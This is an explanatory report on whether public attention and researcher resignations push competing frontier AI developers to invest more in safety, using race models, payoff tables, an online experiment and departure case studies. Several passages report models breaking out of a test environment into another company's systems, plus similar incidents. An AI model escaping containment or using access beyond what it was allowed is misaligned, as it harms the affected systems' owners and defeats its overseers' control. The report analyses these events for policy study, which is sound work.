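# How public attention and staff departures affect what competing AI developers invest in safety

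## What counts as safety investment, and how outside pressure might raise it

A handful of companies, known as frontier developers, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Many researchers, including some who work at these companies, fear that such models could help people build weapons or could escape human control. The companies spend money and computing power on preventing this, and they mostly decide for themselves how much. Journalists, campaigners and departing employees have tried to get the companies to spend more by publicising the danger or resigning over it. They hope that a company that looks careless will lose something it values, and that its competitors will then take more care too.

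The five developers that matter most are OpenAI, which makes the chatbot ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes Claude; Google DeepMind, which builds the Gemini models inside Google; Meta, which runs its own lab; and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which belongs to SpaceX. All seven of Anthropic's founders had worked at OpenAI before launching the company in 2021, according to Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn't destroy humanity*. These five are the best-resourced developers in Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, though together they probably used less than half of the world's AI computing power ("compute") at the end of 2025.

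AI developers compete primarily for customers. In December 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, declared a "code red" over ChatGPT after a new Gemini model beat OpenAI's on independent tests. Ten current and former employees said the company had moved resources from experimental research to the chatbot, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI's ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits* (2026). Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, rejected that account and said long-term research still used most of the company's compute.

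They also compete for capital, and they need so much that a bad year would be hard to absorb. Anthropic had raised $141.1 billion by the end of June 2026 and owed around $450 billion under cloud contracts running seven to ten years, most of which it cannot cancel, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a post by the blogger thezvi that draws on the company's stock-market filing and press reports. And they compete for a very small number of researchers. Google once paid more than $2 billion to bring in Noam Shazeer and part of his start-up's team. Shazeer then left for OpenAI, and two days after his move was announced, the Nobel laureate John Jumper said he was leaving Google DeepMind for Anthropic. One such move can set off others, according to Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest*.

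A developer that slows down alone therefore risks losing on all three fronts. 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (2026) gives this as the main reason companies that say they want a slower pace do not adopt one. Economists have formalized the same concern in race models.

### Six kinds of safety investment

Safety investment means whatever a developer gives up to make its models safe. A developer may devote staff, compute, or time to safety, give outsiders access, accept binding rules that limit what it can do, or forgo revenue. Outsiders can see a little of each of these, and what they see can be misleading.

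Safety staff are hard to count. The developers declined to give figures to a Bloomberg columnist, so the research firm Glass.ai searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news articles. It found a few hundred safety staff among more than 11,000 employees at four companies, according to Mint's *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?* The count included temporary fellows and people who had joined bug-bounty schemes, and it probably missed others whose online profiles didn't mention safety work. Anthropic objected that safety is part of the work of all its main teams. That may well be true, but it makes the claim impossible to check, because a cut in safety work would then not show up in any headcount.

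A large safety team may also do work that mainly improves the product. Training a chatbot to reliably follow instructions makes it both safer and easier to sell. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) looked for this overlap in the tests researchers use to measure safety. It derived a measure of general ability from the scores of dozens of open models, then checked how closely each safety test tracked it. Around half of the tests correlated highly with general ability, according to a companion post, *The bitter lesson for AI safety research*. A developer can improve its safety scores on those tests simply by training a more capable model.

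Compute looks more exact because it is reported in percentages. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, treats a developer's chips as divided among capability research, safety research and serving customers, so giving more to one leaves less for the others. Anthropic measured its own split for one week in July 2026 and found that 6 per cent of the compute it used for AI research and development went to safety, as Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026) reported. Anthropic added that safety research usually needs less compute than training large models. OpenAI's Chen said in September that the company had shifted between 5 and 10 per cent of its computing resources from training towards safety, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). The two figures cannot be compared, because Anthropic's is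 the total share of its research and development compute that went to safety, while OpenAI's is the amount it moved towards safety as a share of all its compute.

OpenAI's best-known figure has a similar problem. In 2023 it pledged 20 per cent of the compute it had secured to date, over four years, to the problem of controlling superintelligent AI. That pledge fixed an amount of compute rather than a share. If a company sets aside a fifth of today's chips and its total stock doubles every year, the same chips make up a twentieth of the stock two years later. A different 20 per cent figure appeared in August 2026. OpenAI's new monitoring system adds about 20 per cent to the compute needed for the work it covers, which is only the riskiest work (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*).

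The source of extra safety compute also matters. In Gan's model, a developer can invest in safety by taking compute from customers, which keeps its capability research on schedule, or from capability research, which slows progress at the frontier.

All of this assumes that someone can tell safety research from capability research. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies publish audited breakdowns of their compute, with any work that improves capability at all counted as capability work, even if it also helps safety. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, also lean toward a broad definition. They would rather label some harmless work as capability research than let companies escape the label by rewording their projects.

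A developer invests time in safety when it delays a model so that safety work can catch up. In August 2026, OpenAI paused part of the training of its newest models for two weeks and put its largest planned training run on hold. Some of its models had broken out of a test environment and into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face, and OpenAI could not rule out that a new model, Astra, had reached the "critical" level of hacking risk in its own rules. Outsiders can see when a model comes out, but they seldom know when the company had planned to release it. When Anthropic said in November that it would put off training its next model until January, Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* pointed out that nobody outside the company had ever seen the original date. A delay also doesn't guarantee that a developer will find out whether a model is safe. According to 80,000 Hours, the people who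 tested Astra told OpenAI they could not tell whether it was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway.

Outside access means letting independent assessors look at models, data and staff. The evaluator METR has piloted risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. From August to October 2026 it worked inside Anthropic with internal data, scores for unreleased models and staff interviews, according to Globaia. Few arrangements give assessors this much, though all are called "access". Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes a plan to embed evaluators with access comparable to that of its internal risk teams. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi judged that Anthropic and OpenAI had both given less than the employee-like access they promised, partly to protect intellectual property. Evaluators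 also have a reason to stay on good terms with the companies, because they depend on them for access.

Binding rules are the easiest kind of safety investment to inspect but the least informative about spending. A frontier safety policy sets out which dangerous abilities a developer tests for and what it does when it finds them. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) reproduces a passage from Amazon's policy on its "investments" in safety research, which mentions a lab and a challenge programme but gives no sum. Rules can also allow for their own loosening. Since 2025, OpenAI's policy has had an adjustment clause under which the company may relax its safeguards if a competitor releases a high-risk system without them. A company can also have two sets of rules, as Anthropic does with a framework written to comply with California's AI safety law, SB 53, and a separate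 policy of its own.

Forgone revenue is the money a developer turns down, or the cost it absorbs, for safety. OpenAI said it would not bill customers for its new monitoring. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that the company had probably given up much of a several-month lead by holding back its Mythos model from February to June 2026. Outsiders cannot audit forgone sales. Restraint may also benefit a developer financially. Anthropic's shares rose about 7 per cent on the morning its training delay made headlines, but index funds had to buy the stock that day, and Tech Trenches could not separate the two effects.

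### Attention, concern and pressure

Public attention is how much people see and talk about an issue, measured by coverage, views or searches. Public concern is how worried people say they are, measured by polls. Attention can rise without concern, as when a resignation letter fills the news for a week but the next poll finds the same share of people worried. Concern can also persist when coverage fades. The finding that two thirds of Americans think AI is moving too fast, which 80,000 Hours cites, is about concern.

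A company is under pressure when it expects some harm, such as losing customers or recruits, paying more for capital, or facing new regulation. Public worry about AI puts no pressure on a company if the worried people keep buying its product and never mention AI to a politician. Competition also creates pressure, because a company expects to lose out if it slows down while its rivals do not, but this pressure discourages safety investment.

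Even a large expected cost may give a company little reason to invest in safety, because the incentive depends on how much of that cost the company can avoid by being careful. Suppose a public backlash would cost a developer *L*, and the chance of one is *p* if the developer is careless and *q* if it is careful. Care is then worth (*p* − *q*) × *L* to the developer. If the loss is $10 billion and the chance is 30 per cent when careless and 10 per cent when careful, the developer gains by spending up to $2 billion on safety. Now suppose the public blames the whole industry for any one company's accident, so that care lowers the chance only from 30 to 28 per cent. Care is then worth only $200 million.

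Anthropic described something close to the second case to its investors. KSAT's *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (2026) reports that the company's October 2026 filing gave 93 of its 335 pages to risks. One of the risks listed was that a serious incident at any frontier developer could damage the whole industry's reputation and bring sweeping regulation, even if Anthropic's own models had done no harm. The company also courts business customers by stressing its caution, which makes sense only if some buyers can tell developers apart.

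### Where people go when they leave

A departure can warn the public, and it also moves skill elsewhere. Some people go to a rival they consider safer. John Schulman, who led OpenAI's work on alignment (making models do what people intend), left for Anthropic in August 2024. Others start or join a new company. Within months, Schulman moved on to Thinking Machines, a start-up founded by OpenAI's former technology chief, and Lilian Weng, an OpenAI safety lead, went there too. Still others work independently, for instance at an evaluator such as METR, or leave the field.

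The effect of a departure on competition depends on where the researcher goes. A researcher who joins a safer rival strengthens that rival, while one who leaves the field only weakens the old employer. One who starts a new company may add another competitor, as happened with Anthropic. Whether a rival is safer is the researcher's own judgement, and safety is one motive among several. Axios lists pay, access to compute and a company's chances of leading the field alongside whether its leaders will use their power responsibly.

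Safety teams can lose staff who stay at the company. Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* reported that Joaquin Quiñonero Candela stopped running OpenAI's catastrophic-risk team in 2025 to become an intern on the company's healthcare applications, and that the change became public weeks later through LinkedIn.

### The claim in five links

The claim that attention and departures raise safety investment holds only if five things happen in turn.

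1. **A warning reaches the public.** A quiet reassignment like Candela's carries no warning, and a loud resignation may still go unread outside the industry.
2. **Concern becomes a cost.** Customers, investors, recruits or governments have to act on their worry, or the company has to expect that they will.
3. **The cost depends on the company's own conduct.** Otherwise the careful pay for the careless, and care buys little.
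4. **The company answers with resources.** A statement or a new policy document is cheaper and may satisfy critics just as well.
5. **Rivals follow instead of exploiting the gap.** Anthropic told investors that the wider industry might not adopt similar safety measures, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*.

A chain like this can fail even when each link is likely to hold. If each link had an 80% chance of holding, independently of the others, the whole chain would have about a one in three chance of holding.

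Recruits may be able to influence developers directly, without public attention. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He reports that those companies then almost always take more interest in the practice. thezvi likes the idea but suspects that some recruits name whatever practice they think Anthropic wants to hear about.

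At the fifth link, a rival can respond in four ways. One is to invest, as Anthropic did when it reassigned more than 100 technical staff to safety and security work, according to Entrepreneur's *Anthropic CEO Says the Company Is Holding Back New AI Models*. Another is to make a promise. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* recounts that Amodei committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators in September 2026 and that Altman soon announced the same for OpenAI. Such a promise becomes an investment only once the evaluators are at work with real access.

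A rival can also ignore the matter. Anthropic said in August that it did not need to slow down when OpenAI paused, which might have meant indifference or confidence in its existing safeguards. Or a rival can undercut the other company by using its caution to get ahead. PYMNTS's headline *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* suggests that Meta did this, but Meta's speed alone does not prove it. Meta would have to have sped up because OpenAI slowed down, and outsiders could not distinguish that from Meta already moving fast.

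## How competition changes what a developer spends on safety

Competition can lead a developer to cut safety work that it would pay for if it had no rivals. Researchers study this with race models, which come from game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. A race model reduces an industry to a few quantities, such as how much faster a careless company moves and how much the first to finish gains. Researchers can use it to identify what would have to change for care to become a company's best move, and therefore what publicity would have to achieve. No such model can predict what OpenAI or Google will spend on safety next year.

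### Cutting safety to finish first

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) is one of the earliest models of an AI race. In it, *n* teams compete to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a capability *c*, equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to a maximum *µ*, and then chooses a safety level *s* from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, so a weaker team can overtake a stronger one by being less careful. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

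A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI works and 0 if anyone causes a disaster. If a rival's AI works, the payoff is 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. Enmity ranges from 0, where a team doesn't mind who wins, to 1, where it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Armstrong and colleagues looked for the Nash equilibrium, the set of choices at which no team can do better by changing its own choice alone. Suppose no team knows any capability, even its own. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount *ε* raises its chance of winning by *ε*/*µ*. Taking the win from a rival is worth *s* × *e*, so the expected gain is *ε* × *s* × *e*/*µ*. But the team already had a 1/*n* chance of winning, and in that case its AI is now more likely to cause a disaster, by *ε*. The expected loss is therefore *ε*/*n*. Gain and loss are equal when

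*s* = *µ* / (*e* × *n*)

and teams choose total safety if the formula gives more than 1. More teams or more enmity means less safety. A larger *µ* means more safety, because a team gains less by skimping when capability matters more.

If every team can see every other team's capability, the strongest team wins and sets its safety level, *s*, to its lead over the runner-up divided by *e*. If it were any more careful, the runner-up would gain by cutting safety and overtaking it. With *e* = 1 and a lead of 0.3, the winner runs a 70 per cent risk of disaster. This is a race to the bottom, in which each developer cuts safety because its rivals do or might.

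With *µ* = 2, the model's formulas give these risks of disaster:

| | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, *e* = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

The finding that knowledge raises the risk depends on the assumption that the highest score always wins. If that assumption holds, the finding could count against publicity, because rivals also learn from a leak about an unreleased model how close they are. *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) instead models a race between two states in which luck plays a part. Rivals who learn that their capabilities are far apart compete less, while those who learn that they are level cut safety sharply. Overall, public knowledge is less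 dangerous than private knowledge in this model, except in races where a small lead nearly guarantees victory.

Teams in both models choose once and cannot react. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, studied two firms that can speed up or pause at any time. If a firm can hide its progress until it releases a product, it can build a larger lead before its rival responds, which makes a mutual slowdown harder to sustain. This model fits frontier developers better than one with a single irrevocable choice, because they change their plans from month to month and keep unreleased models. The case for keeping rivals unaware of each other's progress is therefore weak, at least among companies that might agree to slow down.

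### Exposure and the size of the prize

Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, added a chance that a careless company gets caught. Two firms race over many rounds, and in each round they choose SAFE or UNSAFE. A SAFE firm pays a cost of 1 and moves forward one step. An UNSAFE firm pays nothing and moves 1.5 steps. They share a market worth 4 in proportion to their speed, which gives each firm these earnings per round:

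| | Rival plays SAFE | Rival plays UNSAFE |
|---|---|---|
| Firm plays SAFE | 1 | 0.6 |
| Firm plays UNSAFE | 2.4 | 2 |

A firm earns more by playing UNSAFE, whatever its rival does, and the first firm to finish also takes a large prize. But a firm that always plays UNSAFE may suffer a setback that wipes out everything it has earned. It may also get caught in any round and earn nothing for that round.

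Firms in the model tend to copy whichever strategy earns more. When the prize is large and close, the outcome depends on the risk of a setback. If that risk is below 33 per cent, firms play UNSAFE and earn more on average than if they had all been safe, because finishing 1.5 times as fast makes up for losing everything up to a third of the time. If it is above 78 per cent, they learn to play SAFE. Between 33 and 78 per cent, they would all earn more by being safe, but they end up unsafe because an unsafe firm takes the whole prize from a safe one. These averages count only the firms' earnings, so unsafe play could be terrible for everyone else even when it earns the firms more.

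In *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020) specified that when a firm gets caught, a safe rival takes the whole market for that round. Using the numbers above and leaving aside the final prize, SAFE is the better choice against any rival once the chance of getting caught exceeds about 58 per cent. Between about 43 and 58 per cent, one firm plays SAFE and the other UNSAFE.

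The final prize changes this because in the short race it is worth 10,000 over 100 rounds, or 100 a round, compared with a market of 4. A firm that gets caught loses its sales but can still win the prize, so the chance of exposure doesn't affect the 33 and 78 per cent boundaries. In a race of a million rounds, sales matter far more than the prize, and unsafe firms become rare if exposure is likely enough. A company that expects to build world-changing AI within two years should therefore worry less about bad press than one that expects to earn its money from subscriptions for decades.

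That conclusion probably understates how much publicity affects today's developers, because the model doesn't connect this year's sales to the chance of finishing first. Developers need revenue and investors to pay for the computing power that would win them the prize, so a scandal that frightened off their funders could deprive them of both the computing power and the prize.

Competitors can also expose unsafe developers. *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) models a race in which safe firms can slow down unsafe ones by giving up some of their own speed, and gives reporting misconduct to the media as an example. If the punishment is strong enough to stop the offender, safe firms win out throughout the dilemma zone, where safe development is better collectively but unsafe firms would otherwise prevail.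 However, if punishing slows both firms equally, the safe firm stops too. Safe firms can instead reward each other, for instance by sharing knowledge or staff, which in several scenarios keeps development both fast and safe.

### Own blame and shared blame

A game with a single round makes it easier to see how publicity changes a company's choice. Two firms each go Careful or Fast, and each earns:

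| | Rival goes Careful | Rival goes Fast |
|---|---|---|
| Firm goes Careful | 5 | 2 |
| Firm goes Fast | 8 | 3 |

A firm earns more by going Fast whether its rival is careful (8 rather than 5) or fast (3 rather than 2). Both firms therefore go Fast and earn 3 each, though they would have earned 5 each if both had been careful.

Carelessness can also bring a publicity penalty *r*, which depends on whether journalists notice it and whether anyone acts on what they write. Under own blame, the public blames the careless firm, so only a firm that goes Fast loses *r*. Under shared blame, the public blames the whole industry, so both firms lose *r* if either goes Fast.

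| Publicity cost | Own blame | Shared blame |
|---|---|---|
| *r* below 1 | Both Fast | Both Fast |
| *r* between 1 and 3 | One Careful, one Fast | Both Fast |
| *r* above 3 | Both Careful | Both Fast or both Careful |

Under own blame with *r* = 4, a developer that goes Fast now earns 4 against a careful rival and −1 against a fast one. A developer that goes Careful earns 5 and 2 against the same rivals, so Careful is better whatever the rival does. This holds for any *r* above 3.

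With *r* = 2, a firm facing a careful rival still earns more by going Fast (6) than by going Careful (5). A firm facing a fast rival earns more by going Careful (2) than by going Fast (1). One firm therefore goes Careful and earns 2, while the other goes Fast and earns 6. Publicity has made one company safer, but its rival has taken advantage of that to get ahead. Each firm would prefer to be the fast one, so moderate publicity may also start a contest over which of them has to be careful.

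Under shared blame, no amount of publicity guarantees that both firms will go Careful. Suppose *r* = 100 and both firms are going Fast, each losing 97. A firm that switched to Careful would lose 98, because it would still share the blame for its rival and would also fall behind. Once *r* reaches 3, both going Careful is stable too, since a firm that switched to Fast would earn no more than 5. But nothing in the game moves the firms from both going Fast to both going Careful.

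Blame usually falls somewhere in between. Suppose a careful firm suffers a fraction *k* of the cost that falls on its fast rival. Careful is then the better choice against a fast rival if *r* × (1 − *k*) is more than 1. As long as *k* is no more than two thirds, Careful is the better choice against any rival once *r* exceeds 3. If *k* is 0.9, *r* has to exceed 10. A careful company therefore has to escape a fair part of the blame, but not all of it. Anthropic's warning to investors about incidents at other developers suggests that it doesn't expect to escape the blame entirely.

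Publicity can therefore make companies careful in two ways. Either the blame falls mainly on the careless company, or the companies coordinate. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, written when all three were at OpenAI, set out what makes coordination more likely. Suppose a firm believes that its rival will cooperate with probability *p*. Cooperating makes sense if

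*p* × (payoff if both cooperate) + (1 − *p*) × (payoff from cooperating alone)

is greater than

*p* × (payoff from defecting alone) + (1 − *p*) × (payoff if both defect).

They drew five conditions from this. The first is high trust, meaning a high *p*. The other four concern the payoffs, and each corresponds to a number in the example:

- **Shared upside:** cooperation pays both firms well (raise the 5).
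- **Low exposure:** a firm that cooperates alone loses little (raise the 2).
- **Low advantage:** a firm gains little by exploiting a cooperative rival (lower the 8).
- **Shared downside:** both firms suffer if neither cooperates (lower the 3).

In the original example, trust alone isn't enough, because a firm certain that its rival would be careful would still take the payoff of 8. Own blame lowers the 8 and the 3, which favours care. Shared blame lowers them too, but it also lowers the 2, which makes it more dangerous to be careful alone. Even so, a larger shared cost makes coordination easier. When *r* is above 3, a firm should go Careful if it thinks its rival's chance of doing the same is more than 1/(*r* − 2). This threshold is 50 per cent when *r* = 4 and 10 per cent when *r* = 12. Askell and colleagues add that companies can build this trust by being open about their intentions and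 conduct.

Companies may also hold back because they all fear the same disaster. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a disaster ends both firms' profits. When the danger is low, the firms race. At intermediate levels, they may race or slow down together, and at high levels, racing is no longer an equilibrium. The danger depends on how far the leading firm has moved ahead of safety research, so the leader can reduce it by pausing. In the shared-blame example, by contrast, a careful firm cannot reduce the blame its rival attracts.

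*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) gives illustrative figures for the benefit of coordination. Three competing labs take 18 months to go from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that outperforms human scientists in every field, with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule, they would take 69 months, with a 4.1 per cent chance. If only one lab slows to the coordinated pace, the others slow down by less, and the risk falls much less than under the common rule. Requiring every lab to give a quarter of its compute to safety, without limiting speed, still leaves a 53.6 per cent chance of catastrophe. These figures are not forecasts, because the 75 per cent and the 18 months come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project. They suggest that persuading one company to hire more safety researchers could matter much less than getting all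 of them to slow down.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) finds that splitting the same resources among more firms shifts those resources from safety to speed. Beyond a critical market size, firms keep racing even though they expect reaching the goal to leave them worse off. Leaving one developer to found another has this drawback, however careful the new developer is.

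### People in an experimental race

All these results depend on assumptions about how companies choose. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people choose when playing a version of Han's game for money. They recruited 471 people online and analysed the choices of 338, in 172 pairs. The two participants in each pair played competing companies. Every round, each chose Safe, which moved them one step, or Unsafe, which moved them 1.5 steps. The earnings per round were the same as in the SAFE/UNSAFE table above.

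The game lasted at least five rounds, with a 20 per cent chance of ending after the fifth and each later round. The participant who had moved furthest won 100 units, worth £2, and participants who tied split the prize. A winner could then suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the game. The chance of this rose with the share of Unsafe choices, to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent depending on the group.

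| Maximum setback risk | Participants | Unsafe choices |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 97 | 64.0% |
| 60% | 105 | 55.8% |
| 90% | 136 | 56.4% |

Fernández Domingos and Han predicted before the study that people would choose Unsafe less often in the 90 per cent group than in the 60 per cent group, and that people's general appetite for risk would affect their choices. The results supported neither prediction. The difference between the 60 and 90 per cent groups was close to zero (a standardised effect of 0.03). People in the 10 per cent group chose Unsafe more often than those in the other two groups, with small to moderate standardised effects of 0.34 and 0.32. But the researchers added that group later, and 69 per cent of its members were South African, compared with 23 per cent of the 60 per cent group. Once the researchers controlled for nationality and other characteristics, the differences between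 groups were no longer statistically significant.

The lack of a difference between 60 and 90 per cent is a reason to doubt that blame will work as neatly as it does in the worked example, because the setback, much like own blame, fell only on the careless winner. In a simplified four-strategy model of the experiment, the only equilibrium at 90 per cent is to start Safe and then copy the rival. Yet people still chose Unsafe more than half the time, so a penalty large enough to change the best strategy may not change what people do.

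The finding in the title came from looking for other patterns after the predictions failed. The clearest pattern was that participants were more likely to choose Unsafe if their rival had just done so. In the main analysis, the odds were 1.8 to 2.4 times as high, enough to raise a 50 per cent chance of choosing Unsafe to about 65 to 70 per cent. But in the analysis the researchers had planned in advance, which gives each pair its own baseline, the odds were only about 1.3 times as high, and the effect narrowly missed statistical significance. Some of the apparent copying may therefore reflect pairs in which both people were inclined to play Unsafe anyway.

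The evidence on falling behind is weaker. When both participants had just played Safe, each step of lead cut the odds of an Unsafe choice by about a quarter. This result was barely significant (*p* = 0.048) and lost significance when the analysis left out first-round choices. After a participant's own Unsafe move, being ahead went with slightly more Unsafe choices.

The experiment gives some reason to expect carelessness to spread from one competitor to another, but it cannot show that competition makes companies less safe, because every pair competed under the same rules and nobody played without a rival. It also had no customers, journalists or regulators, and a setback hurt only the winner. A person playing for £2 may respond to a rival differently from a company with a board, investors and a safety team.

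### Shorter safety tests at OpenAI

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety-testing its models from months to days, according to Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025). City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* reports that testers had six months for GPT-4 in 2023 but by April 2025 sometimes had less than a week, which one current tester called "reckless". Investing.com's *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025) adds that the Financial Times spoke to eight people familiar with the matter, and that OpenAI had put less time and fewer resources into reducing the risks it found.

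All three accounts rely on the same newspaper investigation, so they amount to one piece of evidence. It is still valuable because testing time is a real safety investment that outsiders rarely see. The accounts connect the cuts in testing time to OpenAI's race with Google, Meta and xAI. That is plausible, but tests could also have become shorter because tools improved or some new models were smaller updates than GPT-4.

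When Obsolete asked about the story, an OpenAI spokesperson pointed to the company's updated Preparedness Framework, its frontier safety policy. That update also introduced the adjustment clause. The clause shows that OpenAI had planned for a rival's conduct to affect its own safety standards, though it doesn't prove that competition shortened the tests.

OpenAI's "code red" over ChatGPT is more clearly linked to competition, but the resources the company reportedly moved came from experimental research in general, not from safety in particular. OpenAI's training pause in August 2026 also shows that competition doesn't determine every decision.

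### When safety also sells

The race models assume that spending on safety slows a company down. But some safety work also makes a product better, so a company has reason to pay for it without any pressure. Askell and colleagues describe the usual economic argument that if buyers can tell which products are safe, they will pay more for them, and a company that sells unsafe products will lose its reputation. They suggest that drug companies don't race to the bottom on safety because regulation, liability and the market make them pay for more of the harm they cause.

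Suppose that buyers like these move sales worth *v* from a fast firm to a careful rival in the worked example. A careful firm facing a fast one then earns 2 + *v*, and the fast firm earns 8 − *v*. Both firms go Careful once *v* exceeds 3, and one goes Careful when *v* is between 1 and 3, as under own blame. Customers can therefore have the same effect as bad press if they can tell the two firms apart.

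AI buyers notice when a chatbot invents facts or ignores instructions, but they often can't inspect a complex model for dangers that have not yet appeared. Many of the worst harms would also fall on people who never bought the product. A business may pay more for a model that reliably follows instructions, but nothing extra for a test of whether it could help a stranger make a weapon. Askell and colleagues add that if AI advances in sudden leaps, a company could gain a huge lead before the market had time to react.

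Speed may also be worth less than it is in the race models. A company that enters a market late can learn from the leader's mistakes and copy its research. Askell and colleagues cite work suggesting that these advantages often outweigh the benefit of being first. In that case a careful developer would lose less by slowing down, and it would take less publicity to make care worthwhile.

The commercial argument therefore holds for safety work that overlaps with general ability, as about half of Ren and colleagues' tests did, but fails for much of the rest. Publicity can add more where customers see no benefit, such as in testing for dangerous abilities or delaying a release.

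## Why some warnings about AI reach the public and others do not

A warning cannot change a developer's incentives if nobody outside the industry hears it. Since 2023, several researchers have left frontier developers and said publicly that AI is dangerous. Their warnings were similar, but one spread far more widely than the rest.

### Four warnings compared

Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, set the best-known departures side by side:

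| Date | Who left | Main claim | Recorded reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Geoffrey Hinton, AI pioneer at Google | Human-level AI may be much closer than he had thought | Newspaper interview, so no view count |
| May 2024 | Jan Leike, head of a safety team at OpenAI | OpenAI had put "shiny products" ahead of safety | 6.1 million views |
| February 2026 | Mrinank Sharma, safeguards researcher at Anthropic | "The world is in peril" | About 1 million views in 48 hours |
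| September 2026 | Jacob Coxon, model-training researcher at Anthropic, formerly at OpenAI | Both companies are "gambling with our lives" | Over 100 million views within days |

Coxon was the least senior of the four. He was 27 and had worked at Anthropic for four months when he posted his resignation on X on 8 September. By the next evening the post had more than 70 million views, according to PBS News Hour, and it later passed 170 million.

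View counts are a poor measure of how many people a warning reaches. A view means that a post appeared on a screen, whether or not anyone read or believed it. Lichtenberg at one point treats Coxon's 100 million views as 100 million accounts, but one person can generate several views. The figures also cover different periods and leave out newspapers and television. Hinton has no figure in the table, but people were still citing his departure years later.

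Surveys give a better idea of who heard the news. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reports that in a Reuters/Ipsos poll that ended on 20 September, 69 per cent of Americans said they had followed the news that major AI companies were calling for a slowdown. That news included much more than Coxon's post, and people may exaggerate how closely they follow events. Even so, Coxon's post drew about 70 times as many views as Sharma's in half the time, a gap too wide to be explained by how views are counted.

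Coxon's warning reached more people than others did without offering more evidence. In Axios' *Scoop*, he said that he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety to keep up with competitors, but feared that it would have to. Forlini (2026) complained in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030* that Coxon gave no documents or examples and proposed no legislation. He appealed mainly to other researchers, so worried members of the public had little to act on. Yet the message reached Forlini's group chat of reporters who don't cover technology, and the singer Sheryl Crow urged her Instagram followers to take it seriously.

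Leike had accused one company of a specific failing, while Coxon accused two companies of taking part in a dangerous race. Coxon's warning gave the public less reason to single out one developer as careless, so such publicity is closer to shared blame than to own blame.

### Anger, incidents and endorsements

Lichtenberg's main explanation is that the public was already angry about data centres, the buildings that house the computers AI runs on. Hardly anyone objected to them when Hinton left Google. Pollsters and trackers, including Gallup, found that opinion shifted from an even three-way split to majority opposition in February and March 2026. By September, 77 per cent of people in a Reuters/Ipsos survey were worried about rising electricity rates. The Republican governor of Texas and the Democratic governor of Pennsylvania, who had both welcomed data centres, had moved to pause or restrict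 them.

Growing opposition to AI better explains why politicians were ready to listen than why the post spread. Sharma resigned just as opinion was turning, and the resignation got about a million views. Opposition grew after that, but by far less than a hundredfold. Someone angry about an electricity bill also has no obvious reason to share a post about human extinction.

The timing of recent incidents is a more likely explanation. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in and Anthropic disclosed a similar incident about a week apart that summer, according to PBS. *Meet Jacob Coxon* (The Free Press Journal, 2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed a fourth such incident the week Coxon resigned. Forlini suggests that the OpenAI incident gave people a concrete example of AI doing something that would be a crime if a person did it. Hinton, Leike and Sharma had no such example to cite.

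But the incidents alone were not enough to draw public attention to a warning. In July, after OpenAI's models had escaped, more than 1,100 employees of frontier developers signed an open letter asking the US government to support tools for slowing AI development. The signatories included OpenAI's chief scientist and co-founders of Anthropic. Their letter drew much less attention than Coxon's warning, even though they had far more authority. They were asking for policy tools, whereas Coxon had quit his job and said that AI might kill everyone by the end of the decade.

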